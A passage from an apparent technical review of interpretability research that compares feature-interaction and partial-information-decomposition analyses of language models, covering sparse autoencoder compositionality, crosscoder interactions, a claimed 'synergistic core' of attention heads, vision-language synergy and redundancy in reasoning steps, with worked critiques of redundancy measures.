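A single attention head can take part in many unrelated computations, so researchers often study learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's activation vector as a sum of a few feature vectors, each multiplied by how active the feature is. Many of these features correspond to something people can name, such as a topic or a grammatical form. The sum is linear, but later layers are nonlinear, so the combined effect of several features on the output can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

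Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how compositional the effects of sparse autoencoder features on a model's behavior are. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one token. To evaluate a coalition of these features, they subtracted the contributions of any of the 16 that were missing from it and ran the rest of the model. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so the full coalition gives exactly the original output.

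The experiments covered six behaviours, including subject–verb agreement and recall of facts, in each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, making 18 settings. For each prompt, they measured 384 of the 65,536 coalitions, using 256 to fit predictive models and the other 128 to test the predictions.

Their main measure, the first-order residual, is the share of variance across random coalitions that no sum of single-feature effects can explain. In Fourier terms, it is the energy of all coefficients of order 2 and above divided by the total energy above order 0. The share due to pairs is the sum of their squared Banzhaf interactions divided by 16 times the variance.

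To test whether the learned features do better than arbitrary coordinates, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random rotations that had the same sum. The rotated contributions span the same subspace and give the randomly masked activations the same mean and covariance, so only the choice of coordinates differs. The learned features had a lower median residual in all 18 settings. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, it was 0.022 with the learned features and 0.120 with the rotated ones.

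This is good evidence that the rest of the network processes the learned features fairly separately, but it doesn't show that the network responds to each one linearly. Each feature is either kept or removed in these games, so even a strongly nonlinear response to one feature counts as a first-order effect. Mixing the features by rotation turns that nonlinearity into interactions.

Adding pair terms improved the predictions in every setting, raising the average rank correlation between predicted and actual values from 0.978 to 0.996. Using the same number of random third-order terms instead worked less well, so the gain does not come merely from having more coefficients. But single features already ranked coalitions almost perfectly, so the interactions are a small correction for most of these behaviours.

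They were much larger in a steering experiment that added feature directions to Llama-3.1 8B instead of removing active ones. The researchers tried 1,024 combinations of 16 steering directions from earlier work and measured the model's overall response on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark.

| Prediction from | Rank correlation | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Single directions | 0.587 | 0.642 |
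| Single directions and pairs | 0.779 | 0.389 |

Someone who tests steering directions one at a time could therefore easily choose a poor combination. Including pairwise interactions explains much more of the variance, but 39% remains unexplained. Some of this is probably due to higher-order interactions and some to fitting error, because the researchers fitted the pairwise model's 137 coefficients to 512 combinations. They warn against treating the second-order residual in the prompt-level experiments as precise. It still changed by about 21% when they increased the number of fitting coalitions from 224 to 256.

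An interaction score from full ablation may exaggerate how strongly features interact under smaller changes. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each missing feature's contribution, the first-order residual fell and single features ranked the coalitions better in eight of nine settings.

The residual also fell from early to late layers in eight of nine comparisons. It fell with rotated features too, which suggests that part of the trend arises because fewer nonlinear steps remain after a late layer. For attention heads, Butler and colleagues found more interaction in deeper layers. The two experiments used different components and value functions, so they don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule about where in a network interactions are strongest.

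### Crosscoder features

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a measure of how these features interact from an attempt to prove mathematically how well a model performs. The proof would be short if each feed-forward neuron depended on only one feature. The measure is the error that assuming this can cause.

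At each neuron, the calculation first finds the dominant feature, which contributes most to the neuron's input. Another feature's interaction with the dominant one is the absolute value of that other feature's contribution to the input, multiplied by the size of the neuron's output weights and a normalising factor.

The crosscoder measure differs from a discrete derivative. A neuron that outputs its input when it is positive and 0 otherwise shows the difference. If two features contribute 3 and 2, the neuron outputs 3 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 5 with both, so their effects add and the dividend is zero. If they contribute 3 and −2, the outputs are 3, 0 and 1, and the dividend is 1 − 3 − 0 = −2. Before multiplication by the weights, the crosscoder measure is 2 in both cases. For such a neuron without a bias term, the measure is an upper limit on the size of the pair's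 dividend. It identifies neurons where features could interact, but it doesn't show whether they do.

The experiments mainly used a language model with 33 million parameters, trained on children's stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounted on average for 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. Adding the measure to the training loss as a penalty raised this to 60% while barely reducing reconstruction quality.

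The researchers then ablated features at each neuron of the second layer and measured how much of the model's performance remained. With an ordinary crosscoder, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron retained 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered. This rose to 63% with a moderately penalised crosscoder. With a stronger penalty, the full reconstruction recovered only about half as much performance as before.

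*Interactions between crosscoder features* also generalises the measure using the Shapley-Taylor index and repeats the ablations with features chosen by that index. The results were qualitatively similar, and the new measure needs far less computation than the Shapley-Taylor index, whose computation grows exponentially with the number of features. This suggests that both methods find similar important features. It is a weaker test of the pair scores, which could differ between the methods for neurons like the one with contributions 3 and 2.

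### The synergistic core

Information-theoretic studies can analyze internal components without defining a cooperative game. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) used a method from research on brain scans. They gave models 60 prompts, ranging from grammar correction to creative writing, and recorded the size of each attention head's output vector for each of the 100 tokens in the response. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they recorded experts instead of heads.

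They then used integrated information decomposition, the extension of PID with 16 atoms that DIPHINE estimates, to decompose the information that each pair of heads carries in its current activity about its next activity. They kept two atoms, the information that is synergistic at both times and the information that is redundant at both times, and averaged each over all pairs that include a given head. A head's final score is its rank by synergy minus its rank by redundancy.

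In models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek families, the middle layers scored highest and the early and late layers lowest. In Pythia-1B, whose training checkpoints are public, this pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually, so it does not follow from the architecture alone. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a synergistic core and draw parallels with the human brain, where earlier work had found redundancy mostly in sensory and motor areas and synergy in areas linked to complex thought.

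This method reduces each head's output to a single number, its size. Two heads could write completely different information into the model, but if their output sizes rose and fell together, the method would count this as redundancy. The researchers acknowledge that this is a simplification.

### How much depends on the redundancy measure

The paper's methods section defines redundancy as I_min, Williams and Beer's measure, but *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes the same study as using minimum mutual information (MMI). Rosas co-wrote both papers. MMI gives the most redundancy and the most synergy of any nonnegative two-source PID, and I_min never gives less redundancy than BROJA, so either measure tends to give high redundancy and synergy.

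Subtracting redundancy from synergy would avoid this problem in an ordinary PID, because the difference is the same for every measure. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues subtract ranks and use atoms from the larger decomposition, so their result still depends on the choice of measure.

A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the activities of two heads are independent fair bits that stay the same from one token to the next. Each head then carries one bit of information about its own next state and none about the other's. Given a list of sources and a list of next states, MMI defines the shared information as the smallest mutual information between any listed source and any listed next state. The table gives the resulting amounts in bits.

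| Next state of | From both heads | From head 1 | From head 2 | From either head | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either head | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column shows the result of Möbius inversion over the sources, which for the first row is 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Applying the same formula down that column also inverts over the next states and gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Under MMI, 2 bits therefore count as synergistic at both times and none as redundant at both times, although the heads are independent. I_min gives the same result.

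A measure that assigns no redundancy to independent sources would change two cells in the table from 1 to 0, the one for both next states from either head and the one for either next state from both heads. All the synergies would then be zero, and the 2 bits would be unique information.

More generally, if two heads are independent and carry a and b bits about their own next states, their persistent synergy under MMI is twice the smaller of a and b. A high synergy rank could therefore mean that a head's activity changes slowly and differs from that of other heads. Middle layers might well contain more such heads, which would be a real finding about the network but would not mean that these heads combine information. Repeating the analysis on the existing recordings, using a measure that gives independent heads no synergy, would settle whether they do.

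### Evidence from ablation and training

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ran three further experiments that change the model, so once the ranking is fixed, the outcomes do not depend on any redundancy measure.

The first experiment ablated heads or experts in order of their synergy rank and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model. In all four models tested, ablating components in this order changed the probabilities more than ablating them in random order.

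In the second, they added random noise to the parameters of selected heads and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. Adding noise to the quarter of heads with the highest synergy rank reduced accuracy much more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant heads had the smallest effect.

In the third experiment, they used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs per condition. Training the more synergistic half worked better than training a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations, and better than training the more redundant half by about 5. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. For each reinforcement-learning run, the researchers reported the highest benchmark score among six checkpoints, which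 raises all the scores somewhat but should affect the three conditions similarly.

Together these results show that the top-ranked heads matter, but not that synergy is the reason. Most of these heads are in the middle layers, whereas the random heads come from all layers, so the middle layers may just be more important for these tasks. A fairer control would compare heads from the same layer with similar output sizes but different synergy ranks.

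The experiments also do not measure interactions between heads. Removing a quarter of the heads could do great damage even if each head contributed separately. Testing for an interaction would require comparing the effect of removing two heads together with the effects of removing each alone.

### Synergy as a test for emergence

Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers call systems "emergent" or "synergistic" without a common definition. They propose using PID more widely and counting a system's behaviour as emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about a relevant outcome. They apply this criterion to attention heads, groups of AI agents, and people working with AI.

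One of their tests checks for positive synergy, with two parts of a system as the sources and their joint future state as the target. With MMI, this is the calculation in the first row of the table, where two unrelated, unchanging bits have a synergy of 1. A positive result may therefore mean only that each part predicts its own future.

A second test needs no redundancy measure. It starts with the information that a variable V, which describes the whole system, carries about its own next value, and subtracts the information that each part carries about that value. A positive result means that V carries more information about its next value than the parts' separate contributions add up to. Redundancy between the parts lowers the result, so the test can miss synergy.

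Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment by Riedl that used both tests. In groups of ten, language-model agents each proposed a number and tried to make the sum match a hidden target, with only "too high" or "too low" as feedback. Both tests gave values significantly above zero. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted a group's performance, but their product did, which suggests that groups did best when their members had different roles and a common aim. One robustness check used a null model for agents that merely repeat their own behaviour, which partly answers the objection about unchanging bits. Another used a second redundancy measure, I_min, but this check is weak because I_min gives the same answer as MMI in that example.

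Their argument about people and AI depends less on the choice of measure, because it uses questions that an AI model cannot answer by itself. The model's answers to these questions carry almost no information about the outcome, and all nonnegative PIDs agree when one source carries no information. People with access to the AI still did better on these questions than they did alone.

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine the parts, the target, the timescale or the redundancy measure, and that these choices limit claims about synergy. They also note that the synergistic core reflects only pairs of components, so it does not measure synergy among three or more heads.

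### Images and text in vision-language models

In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) decomposed the information about a model's answer rather than about its internal activity. They studied 26 models, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters, on four datasets of multiple-choice questions about images. The sources are the averaged embeddings of the image and of the text, and the target is the model's own answer, whether or not it is right. They used BROJA and estimated it with neural networks.

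The researchers replaced the embeddings of one source with random noise of a similar scale to learn what a model would answer from the other source alone. The method therefore combines information decomposition with a form of removal. If a model gave too little total probability to the answer options, the researchers treated its answer as uniformly random. A model that handles noisy input badly may therefore appear to get little information from either source alone, and so more from the combination.

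Redundancy and information unique to the image were small throughout, so the main contrast was between synergy and information unique to the text. Xiu and colleagues then used rank correlations to compare the results across the 26 models.

| Dataset | Synergy and accuracy | Co-information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general reasoning) | 0.75 | −0.76 | 0.81 |
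| POPE (hallucinated objects) | 0.74 | −0.70 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot (hallucinated relations) | 0.36 | −0.35 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA (medical images) | 0.43 | −0.59 | 0.40 |

The middle column uses the co-information (redundancy minus synergy), which does not depend on how one defines redundancy. It correlates with accuracy about as strongly as synergy does, and more strongly on PMC-VQA. The finding that better models combine image and text more should therefore hold under other measures too, unlike the claim about the synergistic core. The intervention in the last column adds some support, but it shows only that models with more synergy rely more on the image.

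Xiu and colleagues also decomposed provisional answers, which they obtained by applying the model's output step to the activations of earlier layers. Synergy usually peaked in the middle-to-late layers, fell, and then rose sharply in the last layer. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that late layers were mostly redundant. The results are compatible because the first study decomposes information about the final answer, while the second decomposes information about the heads' next activity. Whether a layer is synergistic or redundant therefore depends on what the decomposed information is about.

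When researchers repeated the training of LLaVA-1.5, synergy stayed low while the model learned to align image and text embeddings, then rose once training on instructions about images began.

### Steps in a chain of reasoning

The sources can also be pieces of text that a model has written. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, treat the current step of a solution as one source and all previous steps as the other, with the final answer as the target. They call a step repetitive if its redundancy with the earlier steps is more than 1.25 times the larger of its unique information and its synergy with them.

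One solution provides only one observation, so they had another language model rewrite each problem and its solution with different numbers, up to 50 times. They converted each piece of text to an embedding, grouped the embeddings into ten clusters and applied BROJA to the cluster labels. On PRMBench, a benchmark with labels for redundant steps, the method was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for a method based on embedding similarity and 48.4% for one based on ordinary information gain.

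The sample of 50 observations is very small for these estimates. With ten clusters per variable, the usual bias formula implies that a step unrelated to the answer would appear to provide about 1.2 bits of information about the answer's cluster, which has at most 3.3 bits of entropy. The two sources together have up to 100 joint states, twice the number of observations, so the estimates could easily include false synergy. The improvement over the other methods suggests that the estimates contain some signal, but the individual amounts are unreliable.

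Halder and colleagues also report that the number of repetitive steps correlates strongly with the length of the reasoning (0.73 to 0.95 for three models on school mathematics problems). Longer reasoning tends to contain more repetitive steps even if their share stays the same, so the correlation is weak evidence for the measure. They trained a model on solutions with fewer repetitive steps, and it gave shorter answers at similar accuracy. The same objection applies here, because those solutions were probably shorter to begin with.

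### Ablation and observed activity

| Study | Parts | Evidence | Data behind the scores | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and colleagues | 96 attention heads | Ablation | Accuracy on 120 questions | Singles, pairs and higher |
| Ma and colleagues | 16 autoencoder features | Ablation | One prompt, or 1,400 questions for steering | Singles and pairs, with the rest as a residual |
| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | Crosscoder features | Weights and activity, then ablation | One neuron at one token | Pairs |
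| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Heads or experts | Activity, then ablation | 60 responses of 100 tokens | Pairs |
| Xiu and colleagues | Image and text | Answers with one source replaced by noise | 500 to 1,083 questions | One pair |
| Halder and colleagues | Reasoning steps | Written text | Up to 50 versions of one problem | One pair |

None of these studies computes both a subset-lattice interaction and a PID for the same components. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues come closest. They decompose the activity of heads and also ablate them, but do not calculate pairwise interactions from the ablations. Xiu and colleagues remove the image and measure the loss of accuracy, which is the effect of a single source. If they also measured accuracy with only the image and with neither source, they could calculate the pair's dividend.

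Evidence from ablations and evidence from recorded activity can easily disagree. Ablating a head with a constant output can have a large effect, even though the head's activity carries no information. A head's activity may also predict the answer very well without influencing it, if later layers do not use the head's output. Two heads that respond to the same word will look redundant in recordings, but the model may need both.

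Ma and colleagues can score interactions for a single prompt because they create variation by masking features. Information measures need variation in the data, so their results describe a collection of prompts. An interaction that is positive for half the prompts and negative for the other half would cancel out in an average of signed scores, but it could still contribute to synergy across the collection.

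Dividends and PIDs could be compared directly on the same pair of heads. One would run the model on the same prompts with both heads intact, with each ablated alone, and with both ablated, then calculate the dividend for the log-probability of the answer. One would then decompose the information that the heads' activity carries about that answer and report the range across nonnegative PIDs. The 96 heads that Butler and colleagues studied in each group form 4,560 pairs, so the ablations would need 4,657 versions of the model, fewer than the 5,000 they ran.

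One could also combine the two approaches by applying the redundancy lattice to the interventions themselves, as Jansma did for causal effects. Jansma's sentiment example uses a transformer, but its parts are words rather than heads. For heads, redundant power would mean that changing either head is enough to shift the output, and synergistic power would mean that one has to change both. No term in the general version of the method is negative, so the sum of any of the synergistic terms is a lower bound on their total. This would help when there are many heads. But the minimum rule would still assign both redundancy and synergy to two heads whose effects add.
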